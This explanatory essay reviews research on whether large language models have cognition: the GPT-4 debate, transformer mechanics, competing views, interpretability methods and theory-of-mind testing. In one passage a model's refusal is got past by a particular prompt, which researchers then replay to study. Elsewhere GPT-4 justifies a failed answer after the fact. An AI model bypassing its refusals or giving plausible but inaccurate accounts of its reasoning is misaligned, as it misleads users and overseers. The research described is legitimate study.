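# Is cognition emerging in large language models? The studies proposed since GPT-4

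## What GPT-4 left unanswered, and the concepts needed to test it

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes which piece of text is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Whether they have anything that could be called cognition became a pressing question in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 scored in about the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored in about the bottom 10%.

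That same month, a Microsoft Research group led by Sébastien Bubeck published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. The group had used GPT-4 while OpenAI was still developing it, and thought it could reasonably count as "an early (yet still incomplete) version" of artificial general intelligence, meaning a system whose abilities range about as widely as a person's. According to *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability* (Grzankowski, 2024), the group gave GPT-4 tasks in mathematics, coding, vision, medicine, law and psychology, many of them modelled on tests for people and animals. They mainly judged it by its ability to combine knowledge from different fields, and deliberately asked for odd combinations so that a memorised answer would be of little use.

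The best-known result is a drawing of a unicorn. In Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* (2023), a podcast interview, Bubeck said that after testing GPT-4 on mathematical puzzles and poetry analysis, he still wondered whether the answers were somewhere on the internet. One night he asked it to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language that describes pictures as code. The code produced a crude but recognisable animal with a horn and tail. Bubeck was sure that nobody had ever put a TikZ unicorn online, and concluded that the model "really understood something". At a later panel, according to Communications of the ACM's *What Would the Chatbot Say?*, he happily granted that the picture was ugly, because his point was that GPT-4 hadn't copied it.

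Another piece of evidence was a conversation about undergraduate mathematics in which GPT-4 got one expression wrong. The group took the rest of the conversation as proof that the mistake did "not reflect a lack of understanding". A sceptic could equally treat the correct lines as the accident. Bubeck himself reported failures that a sceptic could cite. GPT-4 could solve Olympiad-level problems and then fail to add two numbers. When he asked it to change one digit of an arithmetic equality to alter the result in a given way, it picked a digit more or less at random, failed, and then justified the failure.

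### Why the drawing could not settle it

Part of the trouble was that OpenAI disclosed little about GPT-4. It said that the model had learned from public and licensed data, but withheld the model's size, the computing power used to train it, the way the dataset was built and the training method. Bubeck's belief about unicorns was plausible, but outsiders couldn't check it against the training data. OpenAI itself found that parts of BIG-bench, a large public collection of test tasks, had ended up in GPT-4's training set, a problem researchers call contamination, and it dropped the benchmark from its results. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) points out that when a company keeps both the data and the weights (the numbers that a network learns in training) private, behaviour is often the only evidence left.

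The trials were also informal, as the Microsoft group acknowledged when it called its approach "somewhat subjective and informal". A striking transcript shows what a model did once, with one wording. It takes repeated, controlled trials to find out how often the model would do the same again and whether a small change to the task would make it fail.

Even if the trials had been rigorous and the data public, the same output could have come from very different processes. Grzankowski illustrates this with a horse and an imaginary machine. Clever Hans, a famous horse of the early 1900s, tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof. Investigators varied the audience, the blinkers and the questioner, and found that Hans succeeded when the questioner knew the answer. He was picking up cues that people gave unintentionally. Blockhead, a machine the philosopher Ned Block described in 1981, stores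 every sensible conversation up to some length and looks up its next line. Hans failed once investigators tried the right behavioural test, but Blockhead would pass any test that fits within its stored conversations, even though hardly anyone would call it intelligent.

The Blockhead thought experiment supports the claim that correct answers alone don't show what process produced them, which Grzankowski takes as a reason to look inside the models. It gives no reason to think that GPT-4 is a lookup table, because nobody could build Blockhead. The list would be absurdly long.

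Models have improved since GPT-4, but how they do intellectual work remains a much more open question than whether they can succeed at it. In 2023 Bubeck named proving new theorems as something GPT-4 had not yet done, and wondered what people would make of a formally checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that no human could follow. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude produced such a proof. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that it runs to 17 million lines of machine-checkable code, and Romero (2026) notes in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that it came with no readable version.

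### How a language model produces text

GPT-4 and the leading chat models since are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer works on tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which one common scheme splits into "un", "h" and "appiness", numbered 359, 71 and 66291. The fragments needn't mean anything. The model then replaces each number with a vector, a long list of numbers whose values it learned in training.

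From there, the model keeps one vector, called the residual stream, at each position in the text. The stream passes through a stack of layers, each of which reads from it and adds to it. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other positions, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. For example, the vector for "bat" may start with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose the animal ones through attention if "baseball" came earlier. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in language models, states as a formal proposition that attention can use only the current and earlier positions, and that the stream is the only channel between components.

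The arithmetic is simple. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026),

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{MHA}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{FFN}}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream at one position after layer $\ell$, and the two $\Delta$ terms are what attention and the feed-forward part contribute. After the last layer, $L$, the model rescales the vector (LN) and multiplies it by a fixed matrix, $W_U$, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. If $s_v$ is the score of token $v$, a function called softmax turns it into a probability by raising the number $e$ to that score and dividing by the total of such powers over the whole vocabulary:

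$$s = W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_L), \qquad P(v) = \frac{e^{s_v}}{\sum_{w} e^{s_w}}$$

At the first layer, the stream holds little more than the identity of the current token, and at the last it holds the prediction. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* explains that the layers in between do the computing. The numbers at a given layer and position are called activations, and experimenters read or alter them when looking inside a model. One run from input to probabilities is called a forward pass. To write a sentence, the program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs another pass. That token is the only new information the next pass receives.

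The machinery described so far contains no knowledge until it is trained. In pre-training, an algorithm goes through an enormous amount of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. Developers then train it further to follow instructions, often using people's ratings of its answers to make the preferred kind more likely. This produces a post-trained model, the kind that answers in a chat window. The base and post-trained versions of GPT-4 did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions, so OpenAI inferred that the model's exam skills came mainly from pre-training.

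A model can also write out intermediate steps before its answer, called a chain of thought. Bubeck noticed that GPT-4 did sums somewhat better when he asked it to print each step. This makes sense because each written step goes back in as input, and later passes can build on it. Developers have since made this part of training. They use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results such as correct answers, and the model comes to produce long stretches of working before it responds. Keller and Eisenmann say these tokens are "intended" to model a verbalised chain of thought. Their caution is apt because rewarding a right answer doesn't guarantee that the written steps describe the computation that led to the answer.

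### What would count as cognition

Cognitive science developed around the idea that the mind is a system that represents and transforms information. A working definition based on this idea is enough for testing. Under this definition, a system is cognitive if it forms internal states that represent things and uses them to produce behaviour through procedures that generalise to new cases.

Grzankowski borrows the philosopher Fred Dretske's account of what it is to "stand for" something. On this account, a representation has to carry information, and the system has to use it because it carries that information. Suppose a state in an animal's brain reliably occurs when ripe fruit hangs overhead. The state becomes a representation of fruit only when learning recruits it to make the animal reach up, and does so because the state indicates fruit.

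Clever Hans had internal states that stood for the movements of the people around him, not the sums, and he used them skilfully on questions he had never met before. It is therefore more useful to ask what a model's internal states stand for, and what the model uses them for, than to ask simply whether it has cognition. Blockhead fails because its procedure doesn't extend to anything outside the list. A thermostat has a metal strip that an engineer put there to switch on the boiler by bending with the temperature, but one fixed response to one quantity doesn't extend to new cases either.

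Some critics require more than this. The computer scientist James Hendler told Communications of the ACM that language models "have no intentionality and no objectives". The working sense doesn't require objectives, so someone could accept that a model meets it and still deny that the model is intelligent.

Experience is a separate question, because a system might meet every condition above and feel nothing. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes internal states that Claude can report and reason with, but says this doesn't show whether Claude feels anything.

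The standard tool for studying how a model does something is a scheme that the neuroscientist David Marr set out in 1982. Marr distinguished three levels for understanding an information-processing device, using a cash register as the example. The computational level covers what the register does and why. It adds because shoppers expect that the order of the goods won't affect the bill and that returning an item will cancel its charge. The algorithmic level covers how the register represents numbers and what steps it follows. It might use Arabic numerals, adding from the right and carrying, but a register that worked in binary would print the same totals. The implementation level covers what physically carries out the steps, such as wires and transistors in the register or the brain of a child who follows the same steps.

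The top level of a language model seems easy to describe because people wrote the training objective, and anyone with the weights can read every number at the bottom level. An account of the middle level is missing. The dispute over GPT-4 was largely about this level, and both sides argued from the model's outputs.

Outputs can still give hints about the algorithm. Marr observed that different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits. Ku and colleagues describe an example from experiments in which researchers asked GPT-4 to count the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was 29. A procedure that simply counted would do about equally well on both. The number 30 is more common in text, and the training objective presumably influenced the answers. GPT-4 probably wasn't simply counting, though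 the result doesn't identify the procedure it used instead.

People use the word "emergence" in two senses. In the first, an ability emerges if nobody designed it in. Bubeck's example is a network that learns to label photographs and develops edge detectors in its first layers, although nothing in its objective mentions edges. In the second, an ability emerges if it appears abruptly as models grow or as training goes on. The computer scientist Colin Raffel and colleagues, for example, counted an ability as emergent if models performed at chance below a certain scale and well above chance beyond it. An undesigned ability may well improve gradually, so evidence for one kind of emergence isn't evidence for the other.

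Bubeck used both senses in his Microsoft Research interview. His boldest conjecture, which uses the first sense, was that GPT-4's training data were so varied that the system could make sense of them only by becoming intelligent. He called this "kind of a crazy sentence", and expected that researchers would need years, perhaps decades, to find out whether it was true.

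## The main views on machine cognition and the research each calls for

Experts were divided over machine understanding even before GPT-4. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), reports that about half of the language-technology researchers who answered a 2022 survey agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense. The dispute has produced four views. Some researchers hold parts of more than one, but the views lead to different expectations about experimental results.

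### Models exploit regularities of text

The best-known argument for this view is a 2020 thought experiment by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Two people stranded on separate islands exchange messages over an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually starts answering one islander in the other's place. It manages small talk, but when the islander asks for help against a bear, it can't give any because it has never had access to the things the words refer to. Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning, however large it becomes. In 2021 Bender and other co-authors called language models "stochastic parrots". David Leslie, whom Keller and Eisenmann quote, wrote that the models "stitch together vectorized symbol strings based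 on the probabilities of their co-occurrence". If that is all they do, it is wrong to describe them as thinking.

There are good replies to the octopus argument. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that much of a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts. Nobody has perceived a prime number, for example, and text is a good place to learn how primes relate to other things. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen point out that people can refer to the mathematician Peano without having met him, because they belong to a community that has long used the name. A model trained on that community's writing may inherit the reference. Many current models get more than text. An agent that deletes a file and then can't open it has received some feedback on the word "delete". However, van Duijn and colleagues know of no test of whether such feedback changes a model's internal representations.

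The thought experiment can't settle much by itself, but the view predicts that accuracy will depend on how common an answer is in text, even when that makes no difference to the task. GPT-4's trouble with counting to 29 fits this prediction. So do its results on a simple code, where it deciphered 51% of messages when the solution was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one. People also miss typos in predictable sentences, so some sensitivity of this kind proves little. The stronger claim is that models rely only on such patterns in text. It would be seriously weakened if a model were found to track the situation a text describes and use that record to answer questions unlike any in its training data.

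Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, takes a more measured view, rejecting both the parrot label and talk of general intelligence. Lappin claims that models equal or surpass people on many language tasks but do them differently. In one experiment, people and models rated how natural sentences sounded. GPT-4o's ratings of sentences shown without a picture correlated with people's at 0.89, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. But when text comes before a sentence, people's ratings drift towards the middle of the scale, so that bad sentences seem better and good ones worse. When a picture comes first, people's ratings barely drift, but the models' ratings do. The experimenters suggest that people can set a picture aside while they judge a sentence, whereas a model keeps it as part of the context.

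Lappin also argues that models rely on pattern recognition more than on general reasoning. This argument is weaker now because much of its evidence comes from older models. These include BERT, from 2018, and GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which lost accuracy quickly as routing and packing puzzles grew larger. The experimenters didn't test people on those puzzles, and it's hard to draw conclusions from the results about a model such as Claude, which helped to produce the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The evidence about pictures should last longer because it concerns how models arrive at their ratings, and a model could give excellent ratings and still show the drift.

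Lappin proposes restricting models' training data and processing until they use language more as people do, which could show where the differences come from. For instance, if a model with a smaller memory had the same trouble with long sentences as people do, memory would be a good explanation of why ordinary models do better. Lappin also proposes redesigning models to make their stories more coherent and less predictable, and improving their ability to extend reasoning to unfamiliar domains from a few examples.

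### Models have acquired functions that count as cognition in people

Other researchers judge a system by what it does with information. If a model does what counts as reasoning or memory in a person, they see no good reason not to use the same word for it. Keller and Eisenmann defend the possibility of machine cognition by arguing against two assumptions that they find behind many denials of it.

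One assumption is that a simple training objective can only produce simple processing. Evolution also has simple objectives, survival and reproduction, yet animals came to defend territory and form social bonds because these behaviors served those objectives. Training a network to predict text might likewise produce complex processing. The other assumption is that a system either has an ability at the human level or lacks it altogether. Abilities such as reasoning about other people's beliefs vary even among humans, so Keller and Eisenmann think it is a mistake to infer from some failures that a model lacks the ability altogether.

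One test of whether models reason about minds uses a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". A person who can't see inside will expect chocolate. When the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 often failed to recognise that the person would see the popcorn. Ullman concluded that models probably don't reason about minds. Pi and colleagues later found that many such errors disappeared when the text spelled out what transparency implies, which suggests that the model was missing the fact that people can see into a transparent bag. A sceptic could answer that the extra sentence supplies most of the solution.

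The analogy with evolution shows that prediction could produce cognition, but not that it has, and Keller and Eisenmann conclude only that it is "premature to outright dismiss the possibility". Their second argument makes the view harder to test. If every failure can pass for a partial ability, failures no longer count against the view, and its proponents need to name some other result that would.

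If models have acquired human cognitive functions, researchers should find intermediate steps inside them that serve the same function as the corresponding steps in people, and disrupting a step should damage the ability that depends on it. Evidence that an apparently general ability is a large collection of narrow tricks would count against this view. Nikankin and colleagues found something like this in arithmetic, where the models they examined used many small rules that each covered a limited pattern of numbers.

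Keller and Eisenmann call for methods like those of neuroscience. Brain researchers train classifiers on scans to learn what information a region holds, but each point in a scan averages the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons. In a language model, the same kind of classifier can use the exact value of every activation. Researchers use a more ambitious method, circuit analysis, to try to work out how groups of components carry out an algorithm. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache have proposed experiments on one function, a shared internal workspace.

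### Models have cognition of another kind

It's also possible that models have cognition that human categories fit badly. In a 2023 review of the debate, Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer suggested that the question of whether models understand may have no single answer, and that researchers may have to distinguish several kinds of understanding.

A small transformer that learned modular addition shows what a different kind of competence might look like. Modular addition is the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 plus 5 is 2. As Millière and Buckner (2024) describe in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, the network turned each number into a rotation around a circle, combined the two rotations, and then checked which answer would undo the result. Few people would add this way, but the method is general and works on sums that weren't in the network's training data.

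If this view is right, tests made for people should mislead in both directions. Cognitive scientists have long distinguished competence, the underlying ability, from performance, how the ability shows on a particular occasion. A child may fail a test about beliefs because she doesn't follow the wording of the question. Sceptics usually use the distinction to explain away language models' successes, since a high score can come from memorised patterns. Millière and Buckner point out that it can also explain away failure. A model may have an ability and still fail because of the prompt's format or the way the text splits into tokens. Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf call it "anthropocentric bias" to dismiss an ability because a model doesn't achieve it in a recognisably human way, or to hold models to standards that people wouldn't meet.

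Lappin describes a case where the testing conditions may have mattered a great deal. In "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car", the verb "holds" has to agree with "man". Lakretz and colleagues found that versions of two early transformers, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, were almost perfect on such sentences without "near the cabinet" but did worse than chance when the phrase was included. People generally do better than the models on the longer sentences, but people in such experiments receive instructions, and the models had received none. Andrew Lampinen put two example sentences in the prompt, which was still less information than people had received. The smaller of two Chinchilla models then did at least as well as people.

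This doesn't prove that GPT-2 had the ability all along. Lampinen used different and larger models, and examples in a prompt might teach a task as well as explain it. To show that the test conditions were hiding an ability, a researcher would have to keep the model fixed and change only the suspected obstacle. Van Duijn and colleagues mention one way to do this for base models, which often can't answer in the format a test requires. The researcher can instead compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible completions.

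Millière and Buckner say that any appeal to a performance limit needs independent evidence, because otherwise it can be used to rescue any theory from any failure. They also call talk of "alien intelligence" "an almost complete dodge" when nobody explains how to assess it. To make the view testable, its proponents have to specify in advance where a model's pattern of difficulty will differ from people's. There would be no reason to hold the view if, once researchers had removed the obstacles, models found the same things hard as people do and reached their answers by the same steps. It would also be hard to defend if the only remaining errors followed word frequency.

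### The measurements have to be sound first

Some critics think most of the evidence can't yet support a verdict either way. *GPT-ology, Computational Models, Silicon Sampling* (Ong, 2024) uses "GPT-ology" for research that gives a model a task and draws conclusions about its abilities. Reversing the order of the answer options can change the results. Companies also update their models and withdraw old versions, so other researchers may be unable to repeat an experiment. When GPT kept giving unhappy first-person stories a happy ending, outsiders couldn't tell whether this came from its training text or from the company's later adjustments.

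Ong also points out an asymmetry that is a problem for sceptics. If a model trained only on text can do something, then learning from text is sufficient for doing it. But a model's failure does not show that whatever it lacks is necessary, because the next model may succeed without it. Lists of failures are therefore weak evidence about what such systems can ever do. Successes are also imperfect evidence, since a model may have seen the test in training.

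Even a clean success on a test does not establish how the model achieved it. In *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) set out four stages for comparing models with people. Researchers adapt the task, state how the model's output corresponds to a human measure, compare the results, and repeat the comparison across different models. Their example is Raven's Progressive Matrices, a visual puzzle test that Webb and colleagues turned into grids of digits so that a language model could take it.

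The second stage, which Shah and colleagues call the linking hypothesis, does more work than it seems to. A researcher can simply ask the model for the missing digits. Another option is to measure surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a token $w_t$ after the tokens before it:

$$\text{surprisal}(w_t) = -\log P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

High surprisal then stands in for a long human response time. A researcher might instead count the tokens in the model's written reasoning, assuming that more tokens mean more effort. A model can resemble people closely by one of these measures and hardly at all by another, so any claim of resemblance depends on the link as well as the model. Shah and colleagues mainly ask when a model can help explain human thought, but the same problem arises for anyone who uses a score to draw conclusions about the model.

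This view predicts that supposed measures of one ability will often disagree, and that conclusions will shift with the wording, the link and the model version. It would be much weaker if independent measures agreed across all of these and also predicted how a model behaves on quite different tasks. It is compatible with each of the other views, since someone could be convinced that models think while believing that nobody has shown it properly.

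Trott (2023), in *In cautious defense of LLM-ology*, considers a more radical doubt about whether the whole field is worth the effort. One objection is that findings about one model may be obsolete by the next release. Another is that a language model is a tool, so studying it might be like running experiments on a toaster. Trott grants that these objections have force but replies that the builders of the first toasters knew how they worked, while nobody knows how a language model's behaviour arises from its training. Trott's own complaint is that people rarely state their hypotheses clearly enough to know what would count as evidence for or against them.

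### Programmes that look inside the model

Grzankowski also objects to how the Microsoft group tested GPT-4. When a child passes a reasoning test, psychologists can infer that something similar is going on in the child and in an adult, because they know that the two brains are alike. With more caution, they can say the same of a crow that bends straw to fetch food. Nobody has this background knowledge about a language model, which runs on silicon and learned from a vast amount of internet text. Passing the same test may therefore not be enough to show that GPT-4 reasons.

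Grzankowski recommends instead saying what competent performance in a domain would consist of, then looking for that process inside the model. In one example sentence, John and Mary go to the shops and John gives a bottle of milk to somebody. GPT-2 Small, a model with about 117 million parameters, completes it with "Mary". Wang and colleagues traced this to a group of attention components. Some detect that a name has occurred twice, others suppress the repeated name, and the rest copy the remaining one. Grzankowski calls this a "dumb process". It works well, but nothing in it concerns giving or the fact that people rarely give things to themselves.

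Grzankowski's verdict rests partly on intuition about what competence requires, as he more or less admits by declining to define intelligence. In the working sense of cognition used here, the components do represent something and use it on new sentences, but what they represent is repeated names, not who gave what to whom. The contrasting case is a small transformer trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Li and colleagues found what looked like a record of the board in its activations. When they altered this record, the model's predicted moves changed to match. Grzankowski regards this as a real spark of intelligence, if the finding holds up.

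Millière and Buckner offer a fuller programme. They start from the null hypothesis that a model is a Blockhead, which only retrieves memorised sequences, and ask what evidence would overturn it. Like Dretske, they require that a representation carries information about a thing and that the system uses that information. They add that the model must be able to misrepresent the thing.

A probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations, can only show that the activations contain the information. Millière and Buckner write that if someone throws block letters spelling a word into a pond, a good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, even though the pond doesn't represent it.

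Researchers have to intervene to show that a model uses the information. In activation patching, they run the model on "The capital of France is" and save its activations. They then run it on the same sentence about Germany, but replace one component's activations with the saved ones. If the answer changes from "Berlin" to "Paris", that component holds information the model uses to answer. They can repeat this for many components to narrow down which ones matter.

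The same technique can test a whole algorithm. Suppose the hypothesis is that a model adding three numbers sums the first two before adding the third. Researchers take the activations that supposedly hold the first sum when the model works on 4 + 4 + 1, and insert them when it works on 1 + 2 + 5. If the hypothesis is right, the model should answer 13, because 8 has replaced 3. Researchers measure how well the algorithm describes the network by the share of such swaps that produce the answer it predicts.

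Millière and Buckner conclude that the lookup-table hypothesis fails for at least some behaviour, though models generalise less consistently than people and need far more data. They acknowledge that swaps often give some support to several incompatible descriptions of the same network, and that the best-scoring description isn't necessarily correct. Most of this work used small models because outsiders couldn't intervene on GPT-4. Developers have since examined their own leading models, but van Duijn and colleagues note that independent researchers may not be able to replicate the developers' findings.

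### Programmes that start from behaviour

Other researchers would work from the top down, treating models as unfamiliar minds and borrowing methods from the study of animals. Jane Goodall learned that chimpanzees use tools by watching them for years, and controlled experiments would have been unlikely to reveal this. These researchers would likewise explore language models through long interactions, then run experiments on what they find.

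Language models suit this combination unusually well. Suppose a chat model normally refuses to explain how to start a car without a key, but does so in response to one particular prompt. A researcher can save the conversation and replay it while changing the location, the urgency or the length, one at a time. Each replay can use a fresh copy of the model, so earlier trials don't affect the result as they might with an animal that remembers them. If realistic emergencies seem to make the difference, the researcher can test that idea on thousands of prompts. The researcher can also run the same test on checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, to see when the behaviour began.

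Advocates of this approach insist that tests suit the subject being tested. The primatologist Frans de Waal recalled that scientists had thought humans were uniquely good at recognising faces, after testing other primates mostly on human faces. A language model's basic task is to continue text, which it can do in the voices of many characters. A personality questionnaire may therefore describe a character evoked by the prompt rather than any lasting trait of the model.

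Several explanations can still fit a model's behaviour, and Trott recommends studying behaviour to find out what the model can do before looking inside it for the mechanism. Ku, Campbell and colleagues organise this combination of methods around Marr's three levels. At the computational level, researchers work out what problem the model was trained to solve and use that to predict its mistakes, as with the lists of 29 letters. At the algorithmic level, they can use psychologists' indirect methods, such as asking a model which things are alike to infer how it organises concepts. At the implementation level, they need the tools of neuroscience. Working at all three levels lets researchers check a guess made at one level against evidence from another.

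### Where the views part

Arguments about the word "thinking" will probably go on whatever the experiments show. But the four views also disagree about matters of fact, and experiments can address these:

- Do different tests of the same ability agree, and does a good score predict anything outside the test? Those who put measurement first expect frequent disagreement.
- Does a model still succeed when the material is new, or when a familiar rule has changed? If it only exploits regularities of text, its accuracy should fall as the text becomes less usual.
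- Does it form internal states that stand for the things it talks about, and does changing those states change its answers accordingly?
- When it solves a problem in several steps, are they the steps a person would take, a different but general method, or a patchwork of shortcuts? This is the main point of difference between those who see human functions in models and those who see another kind of cognition.
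- Do its separate processes share information through something like the workspace that some neuroscientists propose for the brain?
- When it describes its own reasoning, does the description depend on what happened inside it, or only on how people usually describe theirs?
- Which parts of training produce these abilities, and do the mechanisms behind them develop gradually even when test scores jump?

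## Do psychological tests measure the same thing in a machine?

Much of the behavioural evidence about language models comes from experiments that psychologists designed for people. A researcher rewrites the task as text, gives it to a model in place of a human participant, and records the answers. *Machine Psychology* (Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) named this kind of research and set out some rules for doing it well.

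### Models as participants

Machine psychology experiments test hypotheses about how a model should respond depending on whether it has a certain ability, whereas developers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions, to rank models. Because a model may get the right answer through a simpler strategy that doesn't require the ability, the experimenter needs control items on which that strategy gives the wrong answer. Failures also need careful interpretation, because a model may have an ability (competence) without showing it on a given test (performance).

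Hagendorff and colleagues complain that many researchers paste published tests into the prompt, although those tests may be in the model's training data. New items can keep the structure of the old ones but should have different characters, wording and order of events. Small changes to a prompt can change the answer, so researchers also need many versions of each item. They should shuffle the answer options too, because models tend to pick the last one.

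The group still defends words such as "reasoning" and "intuition" for models. Psychologists explain people's behaviour in mental terms even when they can't identify the matching neurons, and the same terms may explain patterns in a model that a description of its activations doesn't. Using them seems fair as long as they help predict what the model will do next. Researchers have been arguing about this for "theory of mind" since early 2023.

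### The dispute over theory of mind

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want or feel. The standard test is a story about a false belief. John puts a cat in a basket and leaves. While he is out, Mark moves the cat to a box. Where will John look for the cat when he comes home? To answer correctly that he will look in the basket, you have to separate what he believes from what you know. Children usually start to pass this test at around four.

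In early 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski gave stories like this to several language models and reported that the best did about as well as nine-year-olds. GPT-3.5 gave "basket" a probability of 98%. Kosinski argued that anyone who accepts the test for children must either credit the model with theory of mind or reconsider the test.

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, changed details that should change the answer. GPT-3.5 kept choosing the cat's first location:

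| Change to the story | Where he should think the cat is | GPT-3.5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | First location | First location, 98% |
| Both containers are transparent | New location | First location, 94% |
| The cat sits on the containers, and John looks around | New location | First location, 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | New location | First location, 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | New location | First location, 99% |

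The question about Mark is the most damaging, since Mark moved the cat himself. When Ullman asked where Mark would look, instead of where Mark thought the cat was, the probability of the right answer rose from 1% to 43%. Ullman also reported an extra failure in the story about a transparent bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", but later traced it to an accidental double space in the prompt. GPT-3.5 had favoured "chocolate" as the thing the character loves eating, but it favoured the correct "popcorn" without the extra space.

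Ullman thinks that one failure like this should outweigh many successes. A machine that gets a hundred small products right but fails completely on 213 × 261 has probably memorised the small ones, so it shouldn't count as 99% of the way to multiplication. The argument is good when the failed item requires only the ability being tested, but Ullman allowed that some of the errors might come from trouble with scenes or with words like "in" and "on". *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen, 2024) changed the story one step at a time, so that each step tested one explanation, and traced many of the transparent-bag errors to a missing fact about transparency.

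Meanwhile, the scores went up. Kosinski's 2024 study used forty stories. According to Keller and Eisenmann, a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote them. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do. The same year, James Strachan and colleagues compared GPT-4 with people on a wider range of tests. GPT-4 did at least as well as people on false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection, and better on irony.

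Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) argue in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* that the two sides were mostly answering different questions. Kosinski and Strachan asked whether models reach the same conclusions as people when inferring someone's beliefs from their behaviour. The critics asked whether models use the same procedure as people to reach those conclusions, which matching conclusions can't establish, as the Blockhead thought experiment shows.

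Hu and colleagues also criticize the critics' tests. An altered story may require more general reasoning than the original, and a company can train its next model on published failures, which makes those items weak evidence afterward. Requiring the human $f$ is a further problem, because cognition in the working sense needs a procedure that carries over to new cases, but not necessarily the one humans use.

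Newer models can handle most of Ullman's alterations. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini on fourteen new questions based on the same principles. Claude got full marks on ten when it could reason before answering, but on only four when it couldn't. Every model except GPT-5 scored zero on all four questions about an object in plain view, and GPT-5 got half marks on two of them and zero on the others.

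In one of these stories, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it to a suitcase while Adu is out. In its reasoning summary, Claude calls this "a classic false belief task" and concludes that Adu will look on the chest. Claude seems to have followed the familiar plot instead of the details. De Haan and colleagues suggest that the difference is obvious only to someone who can picture the room. But a reader could take the question of where Adu will look to mean where he will look first as he comes through the door. Asking people would show whether they read it that way, but the researchers report only models' scores on these questions. The models date from 2025, so their successors may do better.

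### From stories to games

In a story-based test the model only observes the characters, but in a game it has to act on its guess about the other player. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used two games to compare 251 people with 2,099 model agents, each a separate run of one of a few models.

In the inspection game, the participant plays an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk, and a computer program plays the employer, who chooses whether to inspect. The program adapts to what the employee seems to expect, so a good player has to consider how each choice will affect the program. On a scale from 0 to 1, people averaged 0.545 and GPT-5 averaged 0.533, not a significant difference. GPT-4.1 shirked in about 95% of rounds and scored 0.371. When prompted to predict the employer's move before choosing, it scored 0.556, about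 the same as people.

The other game was rock-paper-scissors against programs at three levels of sophistication. GPT-5 beat the human average at every level and did better as its opponents grew more sophisticated, while people did slightly worse. The comparison wasn't quite fair, because people had three seconds to choose and GPT-5 reasons before it answers.

Sohail and colleagues also fitted mathematical descriptions of various strategies to the choices, which is more informative than comparing scores. In the inspection game, a strategy of anticipating one's own influence on the opponent described both people and GPT-5 better than simpler strategies did. The fit was good for people, but for GPT-5 it predicted a change of choice in 43% of rounds, when the real figure was 53%. People who gave more weight to their own influence also switched more and earned more. The researchers couldn't check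 this properly in the models because runs of the same model behaved too much alike to substitute for different participants, however many runs there were.

### What a valid test would need

All these results raise the problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after. Psychologists look for several kinds of evidence for it. The first is content, or whether the test items cover the whole ability. False-belief stories cover only a small part of theory of mind. *CogToM* (2026), a theory-of-mind benchmark, has six kinds of task for beliefs alone and seven more for non-literal language.

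A test has convergent validity if it agrees with other tests of the same ability, and discriminant validity if it agrees less with tests of other abilities. A good control for checking the discriminant validity of false-belief stories is a story in which someone photographs a scene, the scene changes, and the model is asked what the photograph shows. Like a false-belief story, this requires keeping track of an outdated version of the scene, but it doesn't involve anyone's beliefs. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, report that a model's components respond in much the same way in both tasks to the mismatch between the outdated version and the current scene. A high score on false-belief stories may therefore reflect a general skill at tracking outdated information, though the model could still use additional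 processes for beliefs.

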